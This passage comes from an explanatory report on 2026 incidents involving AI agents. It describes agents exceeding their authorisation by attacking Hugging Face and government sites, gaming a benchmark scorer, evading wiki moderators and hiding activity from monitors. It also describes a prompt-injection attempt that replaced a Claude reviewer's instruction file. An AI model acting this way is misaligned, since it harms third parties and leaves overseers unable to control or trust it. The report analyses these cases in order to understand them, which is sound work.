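In a more ambitious attempt early in 2026, an apparent agent tried to hijack another organisation's agent. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), an analysis for the security company StepSecurity, describes a campaign between 21 February and 2 March against at least seven public software projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The projects included some from Microsoft and the monitoring company DataDog. The GitHub account behind the attacks claimed to be an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5.

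Most of the attacks exploited badly configured automation. Projects often run checks automatically when an outsider proposes a change, and some of these checks ran the outsider's code with the project's permissions. These checks are another example of a confused deputy, though the victim's side involved no language model. In the worst case, the attacker stole an access key for Trivy, a widely used security scanner, and used it to make the project private and delete years of releases.

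One project, ambient-code, used an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to review proposed changes. The attacker proposed a change that replaced the project's instruction file, which the agent would read first, with orders to alter another file, save that change to the project and post a false approval. Claude identified the attack, refused and warned the maintainers. The attacker then disguised the orders as ordinary review guidelines, and Claude refused again. That second review took 89 seconds and cost 39 cents.

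If the maintainers had accepted the change, every later Claude session on the project would have loaded the attacker's instructions. That would have given the attacker a lasting foothold, though only in that project.

Sharma calls Claude's detection "the only defense that held", but this undersells another defence in the same account. The project had limited the reviewer to reading proposals and posting comments, so a compliant reviewer could have posted the false approval but could not have changed any files. The two refusals are weak evidence about how often Claude would comply, since a reviewer that obeyed three out of four such attempts would still refuse two in a row one time in 16.

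It is uncertain how much of the attack was autonomous. The claims that the attacker was an agent and ran on a particular model come from the attacker's own account. The account's page describes scanning for weaknesses, checking them and attacking, which suggests that software selected the projects, but a person may have supplied the list or watched the results. Sharma's count of successful attacks varies between four and six of the seven, with five in the final summary. StepSecurity sells a product that blocks this kind of attack, but the public records of the automated checks support much of Sharma's report.

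### Binance: the victim's own AI tool

In the largest theft that involved a hijacked AI tool, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, in October 2026. The FBI blamed a North Korean state group, and North Korea denied it.

The hackers prepared for months. In June, a Binance engineer trying to install an AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded tampered software. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but by then the hackers had learned who worked on its cryptocurrency wallets. In September, they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and an interview assignment that contained malware. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that the hackers took control of two more devices from 20 October and reached critical wallet tools by 29 October.

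The hackers used the internal AI tool midway through this sequence to help them reach the two additional computers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Ori Segal, head of the security company Cybore, considers this the only new element of the attack. The other steps used familiar methods such as a fake recruiter, a malicious file and stolen credentials, and Segal said that "none of it required a model". He thinks security experts have spent years asking what hackers can do with AI but have paid little attention to what hackers can do with their victims' AI.

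Segal's reading fits the published timeline better than the headline of Landymore's *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (2026). "Vibe coding" means letting AI write most of a program. The June download helped the hackers choose whom to approach, but they gained lasting access through the fake interview in September.

It is less clear whether the case involved prompt injection. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the techniques, which could mean that the hackers planted text for the tool to read. They might equally have used the compromised engineer's account to give it ordinary commands, or tampered with its software. All three would turn the tool against its owner, but only the first exploits a model's difficulty in telling instructions from data. People outside the investigation also can't tell whether the theft would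 have failed without the tool, since hackers often move between computers without AI.

### No self-sustaining spread in the field yet

None of the three attacks shows one hijacked agent hijacking another. At Binance, the hackers moved to two more computers with the AI tool's help, but they were still directing the operation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did recruit each other, but through persuasion rather than text planted by an outside attacker.

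Some of the conditions for self-sustaining spread already exist outside laboratories. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 posts containing prompt injections within 72 hours on Moltbook, the social network for agents. People or agents were therefore planting such text where many agents would read it. The count doesn't measure *p*, because thousands of agents may see a post without any of them being persuaded by it. The paper also cites an OpenAI report that, while the company was training its models to resist attacks, injections emerged that copied themselves into e-mails, files and chat messages. Those copies had no effect outside simulated tools.

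There may be no known outbreak more because agents with different owners have little contact than because they strongly resist planted text. If so, the risk would rise as assistants share more files and messages, even if the models did not become easier to fool. An outbreak might also be hard to recognise at first, because an infected assistant can go on doing its normal work and its owner has little reason to read the memory that stores the planted text.

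## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after reading messages from other agents, although no outside attacker had planted those messages. Between 8 and 13 July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up themselves. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

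OpenAI's technical report and an investigation by Wijk and colleagues, both published on 26 August, describe the agents' conduct. Two of the investigators work for METR and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them access to the agents' transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

### A hacking test with unsolvable tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, and the agent must use that vulnerability to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Under the instructions, only the specified vulnerability counted, and an agent that used another approach would fail.

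Some of the tasks can't be solved on these terms because the vulnerability doesn't allow a break-in. ExploitGym's developers didn't include such tasks on purpose, but estimate that they make up 30 to 40 per cent of the total. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent). The developers' figure is higher, perhaps because models sometimes find a flag by an unintended route.

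The unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other: (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. From 7 July, it launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone in an isolated environment. Some had large enough budgets to run for days. About 95 per cent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

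### How the message board arose

The agents shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and they misused it to exchange notes and reach the internet. OpenAI's agents had done this before. In May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note asking whether another agent had it, and similar notes grew into a message board. OpenAI erased a later board on 6 July, when it rebuilt the service after heavy agent traffic crashed it. But according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand the board's significance.

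An agent that had named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task started the main message board late on 8 July. It had concluded that its task was impossible and noticed that many other agents were using the same service, so it posted a request for ideas. Agents had already been using another board for about five hours, but the new one soon became far more popular. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. PHASEONE10841 apparently did not realise that they were following its example, and reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

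Within an hour, another agent suggested a way to calculate the flag for any task, and agents on the board later confirmed that it worked. The agents could have submitted these flags and received a perfect score. However, they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Most of the activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the attack began was therefore aimed at deceiving this scorer. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI was not running such a check.

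### How Hugging Face became the target

The investigators' timeline contains no single decision to attack Hugging Face. At about 08:00 UTC on 9 July, PHASEONE10841 found a dataset on the site with records of another model's attempts at similar hacking tasks. The dataset's owner had to approve each request for access, so PHASEONE10841 asked the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials.

About a day later, an agent called 38148c found working credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them. Early on 11 July, the same agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to disclose internal files. Another agent, MARB051, then dropped its previous project, posted an alert and created a place on the board to organise the work on Hugging Face.

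So at least three agents contributed to the choice over about two days. The first request was for access to one dataset, and each later step made a larger intrusion possible. Someone who read only the first message might not have recognised it as the start of an attack.

OpenAI's agents had also looked for help on Hugging Face before the attack. OpenAI reports that in May, an agent in training used a stranger's exposed credential to search the site for a missing file. Other agents used such credentials to create a repository there.

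### A coordinator that decided to delegate

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. It called itself PHASEONE[big]; the investigators replaced part of the name at OpenAI's request. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research.

PHASEONE[big] reasoned, "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything." It then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, mostly for projects to deceive or tamper with the scorer. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from about 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent on 11 July, as other coordinators became more active.

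Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 48 per cent.

PHASEONE[big] was an orchestrator in the sense used here, but it did not control the whole collective, since other agents sent about 90 per cent of the assignments. Nor was it a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face. Other agents divided up most of the intrusion, including JAN183411, the first to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. PHASEONE[big] assigned some work on the attack in case Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs the agents had to break into, although it judged this unlikely. The agents it sent to check found no connection, and it seemed to lose interest.

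The agents also developed rules for working together. An agent could claim ownership of a shared resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. Another agent checked how long agents had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and uploaded a replacement when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the agent that had replaced the file. In another case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes before it went ahead with a risky plan, and that was too little time for anyone to respond.

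On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name, and agents on the board began to use cryptographic signatures to prove who had written each message. At least 19 agents adopted them and sent 429 signed messages that day. However, at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Recruiters and volunteers

Some of the board's experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them. For example, an agent might have to shut down the program it was supposed to break into, with no way to restore it. PHASEONE[big] often had a long-running agent act as a "recruiter" that looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to take part.

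Recruiters sometimes pressured other agents. An agent called KAM1196A promised to run one of these experiments, then tried to postpone it. Another agent said that KAM1196A had already spoiled its own chance of a good score, that the result could save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. KAM1196A reasoned that its instinct was not to waste its remaining budget, but decided that fairness required it to go ahead. The investigators could not confirm whether it did.

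Most agents joined the attack on Hugging Face without that kind of pressure. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent quickly joined in. On 11 July, participation among agents on the board rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent within hours of the first disclosure of internal files. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour as a reason. The others had apparently seen a promising project on the board and started working on it.

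These figures may overstate how committed the agents were. Some joined only briefly, and the total of about 700 attackers includes agents that did supporting work such as searching for exposed credentials. Even so, an attacker who had to hijack each agent separately would be unlikely to get as many to join. In the worm experiments on OpenClaw, planted text succeeded in only 63 per cent of trials.

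This may have been closer to hijacking than to persuasion. Wijk and colleagues note that the agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions, and an OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some settings. One agent reasoned, "We should obey collective." An agent that obeys a message because it believes the sender has authority fits the description of a hijacked agent, except that here the sender was another agent with a similar task.

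### The intrusion by stage

OpenAI's timeline gives the following sequence, with all times in UTC.

| Stage | When | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 8–10 July | Looked for useful material on Hugging Face and for exposed credentials |
| Entry | 10–11 July | Used exposed user credentials, obtained internal files at 04:38 on 11 July, and ran their first command on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 |
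| Command and control | Evening of 11 July | Set up a channel for sending orders to compromised servers and collecting results |
| Gaining privileges | 11–12 July | Took full control of at least one machine and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines |
| Moving between machines | 11–12 July | Ran code on 41 servers and reached further clusters |
| Exfiltration | 11–13 July | Copied credentials, some private data and four private code repositories |

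The agents went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. On the way to Hugging Face, they broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud provider, and launched parts of the attack from there. They did not compromise Modal's own platform.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same time, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators do not know why, but suspect that something external ended the runs. Activity on the board fell sharply, partly because the attack had revealed little about the scorer. Losing the coordinators weakened the collective, but the remaining agents still copied Hugging Face's source code almost 24 hours later. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July.

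On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to gain administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI did not realise that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face until 20 July, while it was investigating that activity.

### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined the attack between about 08:00 and 09:00 on 11 July. Most of the 100 had several reasons.

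| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 per cent of these agents acted mainly to learn about the scorer, and about 30 per cent to find solutions or records. OpenAI's report puts more weight on solutions, saying that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online." The investigators disagreed with this common reading in a statement to Fortune, quoted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). They pointed out that the agents could already produce the flag for any task before they attacked Hugging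 Face. This seems a strong argument that finding solutions was not the main motive, although the classification suggests that many agents still looked for them.

Many agents had only a vague idea of how the attack would help. The agent JAN183411 reasoned that it had enough budget to "help broader ecosystem" and that Hugging Face might hold logs of earlier attempts. Agents freely shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and the investigators did not notice any agent trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

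The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that believed the attack was part of the exercise. In Anthropic's test incidents, by contrast, models mistook real companies for part of the test.

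Ethical objections rarely changed what the agents did. The investigators describe one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third discovered that it could send e-mail from a compromised system and asked the board whether to write to the owner of a private dataset for access. 38148c vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. But 38148c had itself found the way into Hugging Face's servers, so it applied its limits very inconsistently.

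No agent alerted a person. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it. Others instead took the matter to the message board, which had effectively become an authority for agents that were all breaking the same rules.

### OpenAI's account of causes in training

OpenAI traces much of this behaviour to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results. Some of the rewarded results came from cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to copy the original and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no function for this, so the agent took control of the machine it was working on and changed the time there.

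OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning from earlier training and found that such cheating had become more common during the runs that contributed to the attack. In at least one run, agents had also become more likely to probe systems outside their task. The research model had access to an unauthorised message board and the internet during part of its training, so it had opportunities to learn to use both.

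The collaboration probably has a similar origin. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among subagents using an official communication tool, and believes that the research model generalised from this to communicating through improvised channels. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more frequent.

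This explanation is plausible because the behaviour in July closely resembles what the training had rewarded. But OpenAI searched its own records for these patterns after the attack, and does not report training a similar model without the faulty rewards for comparison. The independent investigation did not cover the behaviour's origins in training, so no outsider has checked this part of the account.

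OpenAI has better evidence that the setting mattered. In preliminary tests after the attack, its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers use. The longer agents worked on a task, the more likely they were to join the board. Both findings suggest the same models would be much less dangerous in ordinary use. But Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents in July, which makes the comparison harder to assess.

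### Six days on site

Wijk and colleagues worked with about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the main message board, a level of access that investigators of attacks by criminals or spies almost never get. To check how complete these records were, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They traced 93 to a specific action and another six to an agent in their set of transcripts. The counts of agents and messages are therefore probably close to complete for this board and period.

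The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts. OpenAI later estimated that these contained only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. The investigators received a fuller set for the last two days and substantially rewrote their report.

OpenAI also limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. They could not investigate the earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems or the quality of OpenAI's response. They also could not run new tests on the research model, because OpenAI had locked it away. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. They state that it removed nothing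 important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

The most serious limitation of the investigation is that AI agents did most of the analysis, because many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), far more than three people could read. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the attackers. The investigators' agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They also tended to accept the attacking agents' view of events, and in one case failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that their agents had deliberately misled them.

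This affects some findings more than others. A count of messages is fairly easy to check, but the classification of motives depends on one model's interpretation of another's reasoning, which the investigators had no time to check in detail. An AI system selected the stories of individual agents from an enormous record, and its selection may make the collective look better organised than it was. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified, although the only ones the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

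### Did the agents initiate the attack?

Nobody at OpenAI named or approved Hugging Face as a target, and many of the agents recognised this. The agents therefore initiated the attack in the sense used here, even though several of them chose the target in stages.

One could object that the agents did not start the attack, because OpenAI did almost everything except name the target. It gave them a hacking task, removed the filters, and let a very persistent model work on problems it could not solve. Sophos has this in mind when it calls the case a containment story.

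The objection is right about responsibility, but it does not show that a person chose the target. OpenAI's instructions specified both the program to attack and the vulnerability to use, which would put them at about Level 2 on Saito and colleagues' five-level scale. The agents attacked Hugging Face anyway, so narrow instructions do not guarantee that agents will keep to them.

UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes an agent that, after a single prompt from a person, listed possible targets, looked for weaknesses and launched attacks. When one kind of software seemed unpromising, it searched for something more widely used. Like OpenAI's agents, it chose its own victims, but a person had ordered the attack. OpenAI had ordered a test, and attacking a real company defeated its purpose.

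The role of the hacking task is harder to judge. It gave the agents a reason to think about vulnerabilities, and the missing filters would probably have blocked many of their actions. But OpenAI also describes an agent that was given a spreadsheet to complete in May and could not open the linked files. It tried to compromise the internal software service to get internet access, and failed. So an agent can attempt a break-in without being given a hacking task. It is unknown whether hundreds of agents with office tasks would go as far as the July agents did.

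### Three claims to be first

OpenAI claimed that the attack was the first of its kind. Anthropic had already claimed a first for the 2025 espionage campaign by GTG-1002, and Google claimed another for exploit_agent in November 2026. The three companies used different criteria for what counts as a first.

| Attack | What was supposedly new | Who wanted an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | A large-scale attack mostly without human intervention (Anthropic); the first open report of an AI agent targeting several companies' systems (Palo Alto Networks) | The operators, who chose the targets |
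| Hugging Face, July 2026 | A collective of agents attacking without authorisation (OpenAI) | No person |
| exploit_agent, November 2026 | An attack with no human in the loop, from finding the flaw to breaking in (Google) | The people who set up the system |

Palo Alto Networks (2025) makes a more modest claim than Anthropic because it covers only what had been reported publicly. Neither claim requires the agent to work without supervision, and the operators of GTG-1002 approved the important steps.

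Google's announcement of the first attack run from end to end by AI appears to conflict with the Hugging Face case. Four months earlier, in July, Hugging Face said that the intrusion was "driven, end-to-end, by an autonomous AI agent system" (Moyo, 2026, *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack*). However, the sentence from Google that Otto quotes refers only to "threat actors". If a threat actor is someone who intends an attack, OpenAI's accident does not count, and both claims can be true. The transcripts also suggest that the Hugging Face attack had specific targets, since the agents were looking for particular datasets and for information about the scorer, although Otto writes that it did not appear to.

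OpenAI's own report weakens the company's claim by describing earlier candidates for the first such case. In late May, agents used information from a message board to exploit a flaw in OpenAI's software service and reach the internet. In late June, agents gained administrator access to that service and shared credentials and commands. In both cases, the agents worked together and acted without permission. The July attack may still be the first known case in which such a group broke into another company's production systems, and that narrower claim would be easier to defend.

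## Traces of agent activity found on public websites

OpenAI let investigators read its agents' transcripts after the Hugging Face attack. In late August 2026, a small group of researchers searched the public internet for signs of agents, without any company's help. On 4 September, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported that OpenAI's agents had left about 18,000 messages on public wikis between May and July. Most were on DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers that anyone can edit.

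*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) reports that these agents appeared to be taking a timed web research benchmark. Their task was not a hacking task, and according to noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, it contained no instruction to collaborate.

### Six weeks on a German wiki

Willison takes these dates from the researchers' report:

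- **11 May:** Agents make test edits on another wiki.
- **24 May:** They start posting collections of links on DseWiki.
- **2 June:** A moderator notices the spam and cleans it up.
- **16 June:** Activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the next week, or more than one a minute.
- **19 June:** Agents notice that a moderator is deleting their pages.
- **22 June:** The activity stops, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down.
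- **1–2 July:** Agents make a last burst of edits on a different topic.

The agents gave each other test answers, which helped them finish in time. They also left instructions for later agents and built tools to measure when they were being shut down. Fortune (2026) reports that they shared tips for cheating, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. In some posts, agents discussed attacking the wiki or impersonating its moderators.

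The posts carried 3,700 different self-chosen names, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. The number of agents could be higher or lower, because several agents can choose the same name and one agent can use several.

The moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. The agents worked this out and made backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ", which the moderator would reach last. One agent posted a notice telling the others where to look if a page vanished. The notice called the deletions a "cleanup/deletion sweep", so the agents may have thought they were dealing with an automatic process rather than a person who wanted them gone.

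Nobody outside OpenAI knows how so many agents found the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests they may have learned about it in training, if earlier agents earned rewards after using it. In that case, deleting the pages would not stop later agents from going there.

### Was the wiki activity an attack?

OpenAI confirmed that the agents on DseWiki were its own, but a spokesperson told Reuters that their activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack, so it would not have belonged in a report on that attack. The researchers also believe that different agents were involved, since the wiki agents had permission to use the web and the Hugging Face attackers did not. But the two groups behaved alike, which was a reason to disclose both cases.

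Most of the wiki activity seems closer to vandalism than to an "accidental cyberattack", as Willison calls it. The agents flooded a stranger's site and worked around the moderator, but they did not have to break in to post there because the wiki accepted edits from anyone. Their talk of attacking the wiki is more serious, but the posts alone do not show that any agent succeeded.

Reuters also reported that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks, and that some people inside the company, including legal advisers, resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. This denial is narrow, as Willison points out, and doesn't address resistance from anyone else.

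### How volunteers traced agents to other sites

Other people soon joined the search, and by 10 September members of a Discord group called Swarmchasers said they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that most of the finds consisted of only a few posts, that much of the activity lacked independent confirmation, and that volunteers had not linked most of the sites to any company.

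Von Arx's group found credible traces of agent activity on 23 previously unreported sites. "We have no idea how much is out there," Von Arx told Reuters. The University of Toronto, whose link-shortening service the agents had allegedly used, did not hear from OpenAI until shortly after the Reuters story appeared.

Volunteers look for the same names, phrases, web addresses and bursts of traffic on different sites. In *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields*, Rowan H-J (2026) used this method to explain more than 16,500 automated requests to the statistics site of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, between 13 April and 19 June. The requests had gone through urlquery.net, a security service that opens web addresses for its users and keeps a record of them. Agents used the service to get around limits on their internet access.

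On 6 June, urlquery recorded scans of UNCTAD's plastics trade data at 21:06 and 22:40. At 23:20, a user called PublicDataResearchAgentT93214 created a page on another wiki that listed exactly the same URLs. The wiki's access logs showed 54 network addresses behind this page and other activity related to UNCTAD, and 45 of them had also been used to edit DseWiki. Rowan H-J concluded that OpenAI's agents were very likely responsible for the scans.

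The overlap of 45 out of 54 is good evidence that the wiki page came from OpenAI's agents. The evidence linking the page to the scans is weaker, consisting of identical addresses and a 40-minute gap. In principle, an agent could have copied the addresses from urlquery's records without making the scans. Rowan H-J also cites labels such as "CHATGPTTEST1" in the requests, but any person or agent could have typed those.

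### Break-in attempts during data searches

On 23 September, the nonprofit research lab Transluce published evidence that agents had done more than post messages. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) examined about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. They found three cases in which agents failed to get data by normal means and then tried to break into the site that held it. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), by many of the same researchers, reported two more cases.

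| Site | When (2026) | What the agents wanted | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico's digital library | 25–26 May | A file from the library | Not established |
| Data USA, a public statistics service | 28 May | University statistics | Same targets, tactics and timing as the wiki agents |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW) | 20–21 June | Prescription statistics | Same targets, tactics and timing as the wiki agents; a matching wiki post |
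| US Department of Education | 17 June | Figures on school counsellors and race-related bullying | Similar tactics only |
| Library and Archives Canada | May | Divorce statistics | Similar tactics only |

None of the attempts appears to have succeeded, and most were brief and simple. The US Department of Education received heavier traffic, with more than 200,000 requests, but Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) mentions only a basic break-in attempt among them. US and Canadian officials found no sign of compromise.

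The agents came closest at the AIHW. *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the security company Cloudflare blocked two attempts, and that the agents then turned to a server where developers test changes and got past its bot filters. Asymmetric Security, another security company, also found successful access to such test servers in a separate 48-hour check of public data. This is compatible with Cable and colleagues finding no successful exploit, since an agent can reach a server without breaking into anything on it.

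Asymmetric's report, *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026), also contains the strongest evidence that the AIHW attempts came from OpenAI's agents. On 21 June, an agent called ResearchHelperY asked on DseWiki for exact AIHW prescription figures for local areas in the state of Victoria. The post matches the AIHW attempts in date and subject. Another clue is that thousands of similar requests were made through urlquery for data from many of the same sources, and their number fell sharply on the same day as the wiki activity did.

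The records also suggest that this behaviour started earlier than previously reported. On 6 March, an agent that could not get Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried increasingly elaborate ways to reach them. Searches for Thai government data and theme-park statistics in November 2025 look similar but simpler. Cable and colleagues think the agents may have learned over successive training runs to get around restrictions, but say the evidence does not prove it.

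### The Medicare portal

On the day Transluce published its first report, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health-data portal, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The portal belongs to a different agency from the AIHW, although Deutscher treats the two cases as one. The link to OpenAI is certain in this case because OpenAI admitted it.

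The agent was researching the cost of public healthcare. The portal publishes statistics for anyone to download, but the agent also reached areas that the government says were not public. OpenAI says that the agent saw aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that Albanese said the agent had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. If they confirm this, the agent changed a government system as well as reading from it. Both OpenAI and the government say there is no evidence that it reached patients' records.

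Albanese dated the access to 18 June, and OpenAI notified the agency on 10 September by e-mailing a public inbox. The government may have caused some of the delay that followed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that e-mails and texts revealed delays in Canberra.

In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response. On 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that before the hearing, OpenAI had also notified Australia about a sixth government site and said that reviewing its agents' activity cost more than $500,000 a day. Anthropic told the same hearing that a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised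 contact with Australian government systems.

### What matching can miss

Matching text and traffic works best when the agents' developer has already confirmed one case, as OpenAI did with DseWiki. Without a confirmed case, investigators can often tell that some agent was active but not whose it was. For example, the 54 network addresses that Rowan H-J examined belonged to Microsoft's cloud service Azure, so the traffic could have come from OpenAI or from many other Azure customers.

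Agents from different companies can also leave similar traces because they take the same tests. The data that agents tried to get from the US Department of Education seemed to match a question in DeepSearchQA, a public benchmark from Google that any developer can run. Transluce said it could not confidently attribute the attempt to OpenAI. In October, a volunteer found that models from other developers, including MiniMax and Grok models, had also tried to get around website restrictions during public benchmark runs. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists no confirmed success in this case. Persistent attempts to get blocked data are therefore weak evidence that an agent belongs to OpenAI.

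Imitation is a growing problem because the researchers published their data, so anyone can now copy the agents' names and phrases as a joke or to blame OpenAI for something else. Traces from before 4 September are harder to fake if an independent service recorded when they appeared.

Public traces also rarely show why an agent did something. In the 40 seconds before the break-in attempt at the Department of Education, the agents sent a series of strange codes for US states, and the researchers could not tell what the codes were for. At Hugging Face, the transcripts showed that many agents knew they were exceeding their task, but no comparable record is public for the agents that tried to break into the AIHW.

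The biggest gap in this evidence is coverage. Von Arx's group found DseWiki partly by asking an AI model, Kimi K3, which kinds of site agents might be able to write to, so they were likely to miss places that neither they nor the model thought of. Agents that leave no text are even harder to find. Majid and colleagues warn that some records were erased or inaccessible, so public data cannot rule out access to sensitive information. The Medicare case, the most serious of those described here, became public because OpenAI had notified the government. Nobody outside the companies knows how many agents did similar research without misbehaving, so outsiders can't use these traces to calculate how often agents misbehave.

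### The same behaviour without a hacking task

One of OpenAI's agents had already attempted a break-in while working on a spreadsheet. The wiki posts and Transluce's findings show that large groups of agents can also misbehave during ordinary research. Agents looking for prescription figures or university statistics set up a shared message board and kept it going despite a moderator's efforts to stop them. In a few cases, they tried to break into the sites that held the data.

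Being given a hacking task may still affect how far agents go, since most of the break-in attempts described here were brief and failed, unlike the attack on Hugging Face. The wiki agents exchanged answers and methods, but there is no public evidence that they organised a joint attack. In July, several agents assigned parts of an intrusion, but nobody has found a coordinator doing this among the wiki agents.

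It is also less clear that these agents chose their own targets. A question about Australian prescriptions more or less sends an agent to the AIHW, so whoever wrote the question may have effectively named the site as a source. But nobody had approved an attack on it, and the agents made that decision themselves. They were looking for the same information as other visitors and started attacking when they couldn't get it.

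The cases linked to OpenAI are not independent of the Hugging Face attack, because all of them came from the same company in the same few months and may share a cause in how it trained its models. The behaviour of the MiniMax and Grok models is better evidence that the problem extends beyond OpenAI, although it was much milder.

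## Finding out who is behind an agent's attack

The volunteers who matched text across public websites could often tell that an agent had been there, but seldom whose it was. Attribution means identifying the machine, then the model, then the account, and finally the person or organisation responsible. An investigator can complete several of these steps without finding out who is responsible.

### The usual clues

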